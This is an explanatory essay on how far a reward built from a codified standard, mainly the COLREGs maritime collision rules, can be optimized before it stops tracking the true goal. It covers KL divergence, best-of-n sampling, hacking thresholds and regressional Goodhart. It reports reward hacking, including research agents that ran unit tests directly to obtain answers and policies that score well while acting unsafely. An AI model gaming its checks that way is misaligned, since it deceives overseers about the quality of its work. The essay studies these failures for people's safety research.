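# How much optimization pressure a codified standard can bear when it is used as a reward

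## Rewards taken from codified standards

A codified standard is a written set of rules or criteria by which a trade judges conduct, such as a safety code, an operating manual or a list of performance requirements. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, called a reward, for what it did, and changes so that later rewards are higher. A standard-anchored reward is one that developers compute from a standard instead of from terms and weights they invent. This is appealing because a safety code records lessons that a trade has learned from accidents. But its writers had human workers in mind, and training can search for high scores far more thoroughly than any ship's officer or plant operator does.

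### Reward, policy and proxy

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, call the learning program an agent, the setting in which it acts an environment, and its rule for choosing actions a policy. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest total. Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated ship this way in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, a neural network took in readings such as the ship's speed, its distance from the planned path and the range of nearby obstacles. It then set a forward thrust and a turning force, and received a reward. An algorithm adjusted the network to increase its expected long-run reward.

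People seldom want the reward for its own sake. For example, time spent on Twitter is easy to count, but, as Gilbert and colleagues remark, users presumably do not aim to maximize it. The intended goal, G, is what the people behind a task want to achieve. Nearly every reward is a proxy, meaning a quantity that a program can compute and that stands in for G.

Designers usually build the proxy themselves, as in published work on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers, ten of them in detail. A reward function fails outright if it rewards a manner of driving instead of an outcome, ranks two trips in an order that people would reject, tolerates more risk than people do, or lets a policy collect reward through a loophole. Missing attributes, attributes counted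 twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task count as warnings.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards rewarded a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, although changing lanes is sometimes the safe thing to do. To test how the rewards rank trips, Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that never leaves its parking space. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

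The other two failed on risk. Suppose that a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash. A reward is then indifferent between driving and staying parked when

U(parked) = p · U(success) + (1 − p) · U(crash),

where U is the total reward for a trip. Solving for p gives the crash rate at which driving still breaks even. Not one of the nine rewards was as strict as the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine came from a racing game, which nobody should hold to road standards. Low collision penalties also have a practical defence, because under a heavy penalty an unskilled agent may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

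The numbers are less surprising given how they came about. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, watched what the agent did, and changed the weights or terms until the behaviour satisfied them. A reward tuned this way fits the agent and test conditions used to tune it. Nobody has checked how it works with other agents, under other conditions, or after longer training.

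Researchers now use language models for much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and reports that most of the rewards are still weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. In a small study, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained policies. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, nine exceeded 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons at one point. That force is enough to cause severe pain, according to limits published in a 2016 document of the International Organization for Standardization.

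The task of ship navigation also leaves the reward weights largely to the designer. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), which presents a maritime simulator, awards 200 points for arrival and deducts 20 for a collision, before scaling. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns uncrewed surface vessels, also awards 200 for arrival but deducts 300 for a collision and 50 for running out of time. Counting these terms alone, and assuming that a collision ends the trip, a JaxNaviSim ship that collides on ten trips out of eleven and arrives on the other breaks even with a ship that neither arrives nor collides. With the second paper's weights, the break-even collision rate is one trip in two. Neither rate predicts how the trained vessels behave, because both rewards also penalise risky proximity and the second design puts a safety filter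 between the policy and the controls.

### How accidents become clauses

A standard gets its contents differently. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) contain 41 rules, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, summarises in *COLREG*. Rule 10 governs traffic separation schemes, which keep ships travelling in opposite directions in separate lanes. The first scheme opened in the Dover Strait in 1967 and was voluntary.

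According to HM Coastguard's *The three channel disasters that gave rise to modern Vessel Traffic Services*, the tanker Texaco Caribbean collided in thick fog on 11 January 1971 with the Peruvian freighter Paracas, whose crew had ignored the recommended routes in order to shorten the passage. The tanker exploded, killing eight people. The next day the German freighter Brandenburg ran into the wreck and sank, and 21 of her crew of 32 died. The authorities added a lightship and more buoys, but on 27 February the Greek vessel Niki hit the wrecks and sank, killing all 21 crew.

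An inquiry pointed to poor wreck-marking, failed radio communication, the weak navigation equipment of the day and the lack of coordinated traffic control. In the same year the IMO Assembly resolved that ships must observe the separation schemes. According to IMO's page on the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*, the new COLREGs were adopted on 20 October 1972 and came into force on 15 July 1977, and Rule 10 was among their most important innovations.

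The idea of lanes was already four years old when the accidents supplied evidence that voluntary lanes fail if a crew can save time by leaving them. A designer who wrote a ship's reward from first principles, with terms for distance and collisions, would have no obvious reason to think of that. The COLREGs address it because investigators traced a wreck to a choice of route. The clause also reflects how human crews behaved when they steered by paper charts, magnetic compasses and early radio navigation, under pressure to arrive. The standard's incident knowledge came from that distribution of behaviour, which is its baseline practice, b.

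### From rule text to reward

A rule must be put in a form that a computer can check before it can be used as a reward. Rule 15 of the COLREGs says that when two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on her starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires her to take "early and substantial action". A mariner knows roughly what that means, but a program can check it only if "early" and "substantial" are defined numerically.

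In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing formalisation of three give-way rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. In their version of the crossing rule, once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the give-way ship has 75 seconds to turn 20 degrees to starboard and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. A verifier is the program or model that checks whether a ship has met such a criterion. The standard score, S, is the number produced by checking behaviour against the codified criteria.

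S can take several forms. The simplest is pass or fail, which Müller and colleagues use, with a fixed penalty for a violation. Their logic also yields a margin, which indicates how close a ship came to breaking the rule, but they use the margin to search for difficult encounters and leave it out of the reward. Where a code has many clauses, a designer can count violations and weight each by its seriousness. This keeps more information than pass or fail, but the designer has to choose a weight for every clause.

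Ranking avoids some of that arbitrariness, because it is often easier to say that one fault is worse than another than to say by how much. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) breaks a written policy for a chatbot into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer contains an apology or judgmental language. Combinations of these propositions class an answer as ideal, less good or unacceptable. The paper then fits weights on examples with a known ranking, so that the final score reproduces that ranking. For a ship, the ranking from worst to best might be a collision, a failure to give way and a late arrival.

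A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for a ship's handling of a crossing might give three points for turning early, two for turning enough for the other ship's crew to notice, and one for returning to course afterwards. Rubrics can cover matters of judgment that are hard to reduce to a formula, if the verifier has enough judgment to apply them.

A small reward for the ship, with weights chosen only for illustration, could look like this:

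R = 10·A − 4·V − 20·C

A is 1 if the ship arrives and 0 otherwise, V is the number of encounters in which it breaks the give-way rule, and C is 1 if it collides, which ends the trip. Only the term in V comes from the standard. A ship that gives way properly and arrives scores 10, one that cuts across another's bow and arrives safely scores 6, and one that stays in port scores 0. Cutting across therefore has a higher expected score than staying in port as long as the chance of collision is below one in five. The COLREGs do not specify the weight on V, and a different weight would change this result.

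A ship that meets no other traffic also scores 10, and this matters in practice. The full reward of Müller and colleagues has seven terms, covering progress, control effort, heading, speed, rule violations, arrival and intrusion into a safety zone around another vessel. They trained one agent on random encounters and three more on encounters that search algorithms had steered toward making the agent in training violate the rules. On 10,000 random test encounters, all four agents complied with the rules at nearly the same rate, 95.7 per cent for the first and between 96.3 and 96.6 per cent for the other three.

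But a rule of the form "if there is an encounter, manoeuvre" counts as satisfied whenever there is no encounter. The agent from random training triggered the rule in only 21 per cent of its runs, and in those it complied 78.3 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for the others. On the steered encounters its compliance fell to 35.9 per cent, while the others stayed above 71 per cent. Keeping clear of traffic is not a fault, and the low rate of encounters does not show that the agent had learned to avoid triggering the rule. The failures within encounters are more worrying, because in a cluster of them the ship made no attempt to manoeuvre and kept heading for its goal at the risk of collision. Better compliance also meant reaching the goal less often. On the random encounters, the more compliant agents reached their goals less than half the time, against 75.1 per cent for the agent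 from random training.

### What anchoring gains

The strongest argument for anchoring is probably that the people who wrote the rules had no policy to train or result to publish. Delegates of 46 nations revised the COLREGs in London in October 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Ships' crews have since worked under the rules for about half a century, in far more varied conditions than any simulator offers, and no reward written for a single experiment has been tested to a comparable extent.

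A published code is also open to scrutiny, since masters, courts and coastguards can read Rule 15 and argue about whether a ship obeyed it. By contrast, only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely fully described its reward and the surrounding task. Gilbert and colleagues argue that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision, and want designers to document their choices in "Reward Reports" that outsiders can audit. When a reward is based on a codified standard, the standard already supplies much of that report.

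Finally, the designer has less to adjust. If the trained ship behaves badly, the designer can't rewrite Rule 15 to make its behavior look better. But the standard often supplies only a small part of the reward, and the smaller that part is, the less it constrains the designer. *Sim2Sea* (2026) observes that most work combining ship control with navigation shapes its rewards around the COLREGs or around velocity obstacles, the sets of velocities that lead to a collision. The reward in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) has a "regulation-aware" term and three others, for heading, progress and proximity, and the designers still had to combine the four.

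Designers also have discretion in how they interpret the rules. Rule 18 requires a power-driven vessel to keep clear of one restricted in her ability to manoeuvre. Meyer and colleagues took this to mean that their small ship must give way to every larger vessel it met, although the clause they quote does not mention size. This cautious reading may be right for a small autonomous craft, but the code does not require it. The 20 degrees and 75 seconds in the crossing rule are also the designers' interpretation.

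Compliance with the COLREGs is partly an outcome and partly a means, and no one has worked out how much it is of each. This leaves a reward for compliance open to a deeper objection, based on the sanity checks. Knox and colleagues endorse the textbook advice to reward outcomes and leave the method to the agent. "Turn to starboard" is a method, so rewarding it seems to bring the same dangers as rewarding any other manner of steering. But Knox and colleagues also list obeying the law as part of good driving. Predictable conduct also has value of its own at sea, because the other ship plans her movements on the assumption that this one will follow the rules.

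### Why the standard is still a proxy

A code is based on the past failures of operators. It mostly covers the situations in which those failures occurred, and includes little about conduct that no crew was ever tempted to try. It also lags behind changes in practice. The previous edition of the COLREGs dated from 1960 and took effect in September 1965. By then, according to the U.S. Naval Institute account, maritime states already saw a need for further changes. The reasons included the spread of radar and the new separation schemes.

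The rules have gaps even in familiar situations. The give-way rules describe encounters between two vessels, and Müller and colleagues warn that applying them naively to several vessels creates situations in which some ship must break a rule whatever it does. The drafters knew the rules would not cover every case, and Rule 2 of the *International regulations for the prevention of collision at sea (1972)* states that nothing in the rules excuses an owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglect. For a human master, this closes the gap between the letter of the code and good seamanship. A verifier that checks courses and distances cannot apply Rule 2, so the clause that makes the rest of the code safe to rely on is the one most likely to be left out of S.

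An official measure can also be incomplete. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the car's autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this measure covers only two of the eight or so attributes that matter in driving. It can also improve as driving becomes less safe, because a safety driver who intervenes less often raises the figure but may let more collisions happen.

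The general form of the problem has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about the difficulties of British monetary policy, and observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from a 1997 essay on auditing in British universities. Researchers in AI safety now distinguish four ways in which the collapse can happen:

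- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a noisy measure also selects for its error, so G gains less than S.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches conditions in which S and G no longer relate as they did in baseline practice.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention raises S without acting on whatever made S and G move together.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with aims of its own deliberately exploits the measure.

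Goodhart's wording is the more useful of the two here because it refers to pressure, which comes in degrees. A ship whose policy stays close to ordinary seamanship may become safer with every point it gains under the COLREGs. Heavier training on the same rules could produce manoeuvres that score perfectly but that no crew has tried and no inquiry has examined. Optimization strength is how far selection for a high S moves behaviour away from baseline practice. The question is how strong optimization can get before S stops guiding behaviour toward G.

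## What optimization strength is and what it means for a standard to stay faithful

Suppose a shipping company records a thousand crossings by ordinary crews, scores each against the COLREGs and programs its autopilot to copy the highest-scoring one. This optimizes for S only mildly, because the autopilot does nothing a crew has not already done. Reinforcement learning can produce behavior much further from ordinary seamanship. A useful measure of optimization strength puts both methods on one scale, with baseline practice, b, at zero.

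### Distance from baseline practice

The usual scale is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For any manoeuvre, divide the probability that the trained ship performs it by the probability that a crew in baseline practice would, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the trained ship does:

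D(π‖b) = Σ π(x) · log[π(x) / b(x)]

The sum runs over all possible behaviours x, and π is the trained ship's policy. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses this quantity to measure "how much optimization we have done".

The calculation is easiest for a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of baseline behaviour, ranked by S. Each behaviour in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the logarithm of the ratio is log(1/q) for all of them, and so is the average. Keeping the top half gives an average of one bit, or about 0.69 nats. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives about 4.61 nats.

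Best-of-n sampling draws n behaviours from b and keeps the one with the highest S. Let u be a behaviour's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single draw from b is equally likely to land anywhere in between. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1), against a baseline density of 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) works out the resulting integral:

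D = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log[n·u^(n−1)] du = log n − (n−1)/n

The log n comes from the factor n, and the subtracted term comes from the other factor, which contributes n − 1 copies of log u, each averaging −1/n under this density. The result is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Taking the best of four applies less optimization than keeping the top quarter, which is 1.39 nats, because one time in sixteen all four draws come from the worse half.

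*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the same outcome is unlikely to appear twice in n draws. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Pass-or-fail standards produce many ties. If a share p of baseline behaviour passes and a coin toss settles ties, best-of-n sampling can't diverge from the baseline by more than log(1/p). The randomly trained ship of Müller and colleagues complied in 95.7 per cent of test runs. Sampling from its behaviour and keeping a run that passes would add at most 0.04 nats, however many samples the developer drew. A finer score, such as a margin or a rubric, removes this limit.

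The distance also depends on where it is measured from. Experiments on language models measure it from the model that training started with, which already gives sensible answers. A ship-handling network that starts untrained steers at random, so early training may bring it closer to b. Its distance from its own starting point is then a poor guide to whether the standard's incident knowledge still applies. A developer would need to estimate b itself, perhaps from recorded ship tracks.

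### The pressure parameter

Many training methods trade the score against the distance. They look for the policy that maximizes

E[S] − (1/λ) · D(π‖b),

where E[S] is the expected score and λ sets how hard the optimizer presses. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain, the solution gives each behaviour the weight b(x)·exp(λS(x)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the policy is baseline practice, and as λ grows it concentrates on the highest scorers. Suppose two manoeuvres are equally common among crews and one scores a point more. The optimizer chooses the better scorer 2.7 times as often at λ = 1 and 148 times as often at λ = 5.

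λ is a setting of the optimizer, while D measures what the setting did to behaviour. If a committee doubles all the points in a rubric, the same λ presses twice as hard. Authors also define pressure differently. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, multiplies the KL term by λ instead of dividing by it, so that a small λ means hard optimization. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define "optimisation pressure" as e^(−α), where in one of their two methods α weights a bonus for random behaviour. Readers can't compare these numbers across papers without converting them.

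### Steps, size and search budget

Developers often have only rougher indicators of strength, and the number of training steps is the easiest to record. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against small reward models, which are programs that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment so that they could measure both S and G. With no penalty on KL divergence, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so twice the training meant about four times the distance. Developers can't tell this from the step count alone, and other training methods may follow a different curve.

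Model size can also be a misleading measure of optimization strength. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher true score and gained less from optimization, but both true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are limited evidence, and the result may not hold for much more capable systems, because Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

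Search budget is the number of candidates that a system scores before choosing. In best-of-n sampling, it determines the KL divergence, which grows only logarithmically, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises the divergence from 5.9 nats to 10. In evolutionary search, which breeds new candidates from high scorers, a developer who counts only one generation will underestimate the selection. Akhbari (2026) points out in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that the relevant number is the total scored across all generations.

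### Selecting harder and gaining new options

People call an optimizer stronger when it selects harder among the same options, but also when skill, tools or access give it new options. Akhbari separates the two when describing automated research systems, by listing the operations available to each agent separately from the search that uses them. The same agents with the same tools score higher under best-of-n sampling, so a higher score may reflect more search rather than a better system design.

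Akhbari describes an automated research system whose agents raised their scores by running the unit tests directly, which gave them the answers. They could do this because they had a tool that ran the tests, and Akhbari suggests removing it. Drawing fewer samples might have made this exploit rarer, but it would still have been possible.

KL divergence is a good measure of harder selection but a poor measure of new options. Suppose a verifier computes S from the positions that ships broadcast, and an upgrade lets a ship's software edit its own broadcasts. D does not change as long as the ship never does so. D becomes infinite once the ship has any chance of doing something that no crew in the baseline ever did, because b(x) is zero for that behaviour. But D is also infinite if the upgrade is a better radar that lets the ship avoid small boats no crew could have seen. An infinite D therefore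 means that the ship has left baseline practice, but it does not distinguish fraud from better seamanship. To assess new options, a developer needs a list of what the system can now do, alongside any KL figure.

### Why equal KL can carry different risks

Even among familiar options, the same number of nats can correspond to very different changes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the true score and to damage it. They advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting S or G, while a small, well-aimed change can affect them a lot. OpenAI also writes in its post that "not all nats are equal". In the settings the post describes, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

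A policy closer to b can be much more dangerous than one further away. Suppose one crossing in a million in baseline practice involves a catastrophic manoeuvre. Best-of-four sampling moves the policy up to 0.64 nats from b, but its density, 4u³, never exceeds 4, so the manoeuvre becomes at most four times as likely, even if it has the highest score of all. Now take a policy that performs the manoeuvre once in a hundred crossings and otherwise behaves like the crews. It is only 0.08 nats from b, yet the manoeuvre is 10,000 times as common as in baseline practice. The distance is small because the logarithm shrinks this ratio and the average then gives it a weight of only 1 per cent.

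Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which squares the ratio's departure from 1 and averages over baseline practice:

χ²(π‖b) = Σ b(x) · [π(x)/b(x) − 1]²

This measure is at most 1.3 for best-of-four sampling and about 100 for the policy with the frequent catastrophe, so it ranks the two as a safety engineer would want. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that policies reach, whereas common practice is to compare only the actions they choose. For example, one wrong turn at the entrance to a traffic lane barely changes a ship's list of helm orders but changes every later position.

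Risk also depends on where the standard makes its mistakes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which studies rubric-based rewards, shows that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm, because the weight exp(λS) grows so quickly. For example, suppose S and G both run evenly from 0 to 1 in baseline practice and agree perfectly, except that S reverses the order within one fifth of behaviour. At λ = 10, the optimizer is 1.3 nats from b whichever fifth is reversed. Reversing the bottom fifth leaves expected G at 0.90 to two decimal places, while reversing the top fifth lowers it to 0.85, a loss about 3,000 times as large.

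How errors vary with true quality also matters. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the score's errors average zero at every level of quality, yet extreme selection yields only average quality.

### Three thresholds on one curve

A standard is faithful at a given strength if selecting slightly harder for S still raises the expected value of G. For an optimizer with pressure λ, differentiating the expected value gives an exact test:

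dE[G]/dλ = E[G·S] − E[G]·E[S] = Cov(G, S)

The covariance is positive when behaviour with above-average S also tends to have above-average G. The relevant covariance is the one in the system's current behaviour, so a strong correlation among human crews establishes only that the first small increase in λ will help. Khalaf and colleagues show that under a softened version of best-of-n sampling, true reward likewise peaks where its covariance with the score's rank is zero.

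Take three ways of handling a crossing, with numbers invented for illustration. Half of the crews turn late, for S = 0 and G = 0. Another 49 per cent make an early, clear turn, for S = 1 and G = 1. The last 1 per cent make a turn that earns every point in the rubric but confuses the other ship, for S = 2 and G = −1. S and G have a correlation of 0.83 in baseline practice. As λ rises, the mix changes:

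| λ | D (nats) | Late turn | Clear turn | Confusing turn | E[S] | E[G] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.13 | 26% | 70% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 1.51 | 0.28 | 17% | 76% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 2.79 | 0.92 | 5% | 72% | 24% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| 4.00 | 2.01 | 1% | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |

Someone who says that the standard has "stopped tracking the goal" could be pointing to any of three places on this curve.

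- **G gains less than S.** Here this happens from the start, since the first gains in S bring only 0.83 as much G. The score overstates the benefit, but harder selection still makes the ship safer. The right response is to discount S as a forecast and measure G separately. (The comparison assumes that S and G share a unit.)
- **G peaks.** This is the turning point, at 0.28 nats. Further optimization does harm, although the ship is still safer than the crews were. The developer should stop here or reduce λ.
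- **G falls below its starting level.** This happens at 0.92 nats. From there on, the company would do better to withdraw the trained system and go back to baseline practice.

Published definitions differ on when reward hacking begins. Khalaf and colleagues place it at the turning point, which they call the hacking threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues require that true reward fall below that of the base policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts their definition. At λ = 2 in the example, expected G is 0.66 and falling, so the ship has hacked its reward under the first definition but not the second. Laidlaw and colleagues use the stricter definition because mediocre results alone don't show that an optimizer has exploited its proxy. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training, they found proxies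 that correlated with true reward under the base policy but left it lower than before when optimized without restraint.

There may be no turning point. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. They measure the fall from the peak to full optimization, so the figure includes cases in which the final policy was still better than the starting one.

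Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. They state a theorem that, for a broad class of methods, the curve has at most one peak or trough. As stated, the theorem can't hold for every relation between S and G. If the example included a fourth manoeuvre, with S = 3 and G = 2, that a crew makes once in a million crossings, expected G would rise to 0.69, fall to about −0.70 and then climb again towards 2, so a developer who finds one peak can't rule out another.

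Finding a threshold in practice also requires data on G. The tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose needs a sample of behaviour with both the proxy score and the true reward. They can get one from a stronger reward model, but a shipping company whose goal is fewer deaths would have to wait for accidents, which are rare. Measuring S alone would not reveal the threshold, since E[S] rises in every row of the table.

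## Regressional Goodhart and the standard as a noisy measure

Two equally careful crews can get different scores for the same manoeuvre because one meets a fishing boat that turns without warning, or because a radar fault makes the other's turn look late. Such errors occur under any standard, even one whose clauses are all sound. A company that keeps its highest scorers therefore keeps some careful crews and some lucky ones. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart. They consider it the simplest of the four modes, and the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it.

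The usual model is

S = G + X,

where X is the error. What the error does to G depends on how often X is very large and on whether it is related to G.

### Normal errors

Suppose that G and X are independent and normally distributed in baseline practice, with average zero and variances a and b. An option that scores s has some goal value g and an error of s − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

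exp(−g²/2a) · exp(−(s − g)²/2b).

Collecting the terms in g gives another normal curve, with variance ab/(a + b) and its centre at

E[G | S = s] = a/(a + b) · s.

If the two variances are equal, half of any score above the average is luck. Setting both to 1 and taking the best of n options by S gives these averages:

| Options compared | S of the winner | G of the winner | G if the company could select on G itself |
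|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The error halves the gain but never reverses it. Harder selection also makes the chosen option less likely to be worse than the average crew. The chance is about 6 per cent for an option that scores 2.18 and below 0.1 per cent for one that scores 4.58.

An optimizer that weights each behaviour by exp(λS) also never reaches a turning point. The weighting leaves the variances of G and S and their covariance, a, unchanged, so the average of G rises by λa. If G and the error each have variance 1, the distance D from baseline practice is λ² nats and the gain in expected G is √D. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the distance, which may be a reason to stop, but regressional Goodhart with normal errors gives no other reason.

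Independence matters little as long as everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let G and X have a covariance c and assume that G has the larger variance. (Their model section defines the goal as the measure plus the error, but their theorems and proofs use the measure as the goal plus the error, as here.) For a high threshold m, they find that

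E[G | S > m] ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m.

The numerator is the covariance of G and S in baseline practice. If it is positive among ordinary crews, selection helps at every strength. The assumption about the variances guarantees a positive covariance, because it keeps c from being negative enough to cancel a.

The correlation between S and G still weakens among the top scorers. When G and the error are independent and have equal variances, it is 0.71 over all options but only about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent. An auditor who examined only the best-scoring ships could easily conclude that the standard had failed, even though expected G still rises with S. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

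### Errors with long tails

These results rely on large errors being extremely rare. As Thomas and Kwa (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a normal variable that exceeds four standard deviations has less than a 1 per cent chance of also exceeding five. A very high S is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high G with a fairly high X. If the chance of an error above x instead follows a power law, such as one proportional to x^(−2.5), an error that exceeds 4 also exceeds 5 in 57 per cent of cases. Power laws are heavy-tailed, meaning that their tails shrink more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score often comes from one enormous X.

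*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens for several specific pairs of distributions. Thomas and Kwa's post gives more general conditions, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* states as theorems. One condition is that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means the sum of two independent errors passes a very high threshold about twice as often as a single error does. All the theorems below model optimization as keeping only the options whose S exceeds a rising threshold.

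| Goal G | Error X | Relation of X to G | Expected G as the threshold rises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with smaller variance than G | Any joint normal | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail thinner than any exponential | Independent | Rises without limit | *Catastrophic Goodhart* |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
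| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law with finite variance | Independent | Rises, then falls back to its starting value | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Finite mean, tail thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor | Subexponential | Independent | Ends at its starting value | *Catastrophic Goodhart* |
| Power law | Power law, both with finite variance | Independent | Keeps rising if G has the thicker tail, eventually falls if X has | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
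| Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Power law, larger where G is lower | Dependent | Falls to 0 | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential, extending downward from 0 | Power law, with a thicker tail where G is lower | Dependent | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Exponential error is the boundary case between useful and harmful selection. Once the threshold m is above 1, every option needs a positive error to pass. An option of quality g passes with probability exp(−(m − g)/μ), where μ is the average error. Raising m shrinks this probability by the same factor for every g, so the mix of good and bad options among those that pass stays the same. Expected G levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, but at 0.58 if it is 1, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from an option chosen at random.

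When errors follow a power law, worse options score increasingly well relative to better ones as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that if the density of the error falls as x^(−β), an error known to exceed x does so by x/(β − 2) on average, which grows with x. A poor option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so it also tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Above a high enough threshold, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse options.

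For example, suppose G is uniform from 0 to 1 and the error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.1. The correlation between S and G in baseline practice is then 0.89.

| Options kept, by S | Expected G |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.55 |

The turning point is at about the top tenth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law errors is to keep at least a share of √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the baseline correlation. By that rule, a company with a correlation of 0.99 can narrow its selection to the top 14 per cent, and narrowing it to the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule leaves out constants, and in the example it would stop selection at about the top half, well short of the best result. It is also far too strict when the goal also has a long tail. In one of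 their calculations with two power laws, the error had 1/256 of the goal's standard deviation, and harm began only when selection reached about one option in four million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of a uniform goal with log-normal error, whose logarithm is normally distributed. In their numerical results, expected G rises, falls and rises again, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* implies that expected G must eventually return to its starting value, even if it does rise a second time.

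Independent error can't push expected G below that value, as Thomas and Kwa show in a short proof. For any fixed error x, requiring S to exceed t means requiring G to exceed t − x, which removes only low values of G. In terms of the three thresholds described earlier, independent error can make G gain less than S and can produce a turning point, but it can never leave the company worse off than with its ordinary crews. One reader of the post objected to calling a mere return to the start "catastrophic". An author replied that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a developer whose alignment training achieves nothing has still had a bad outcome.

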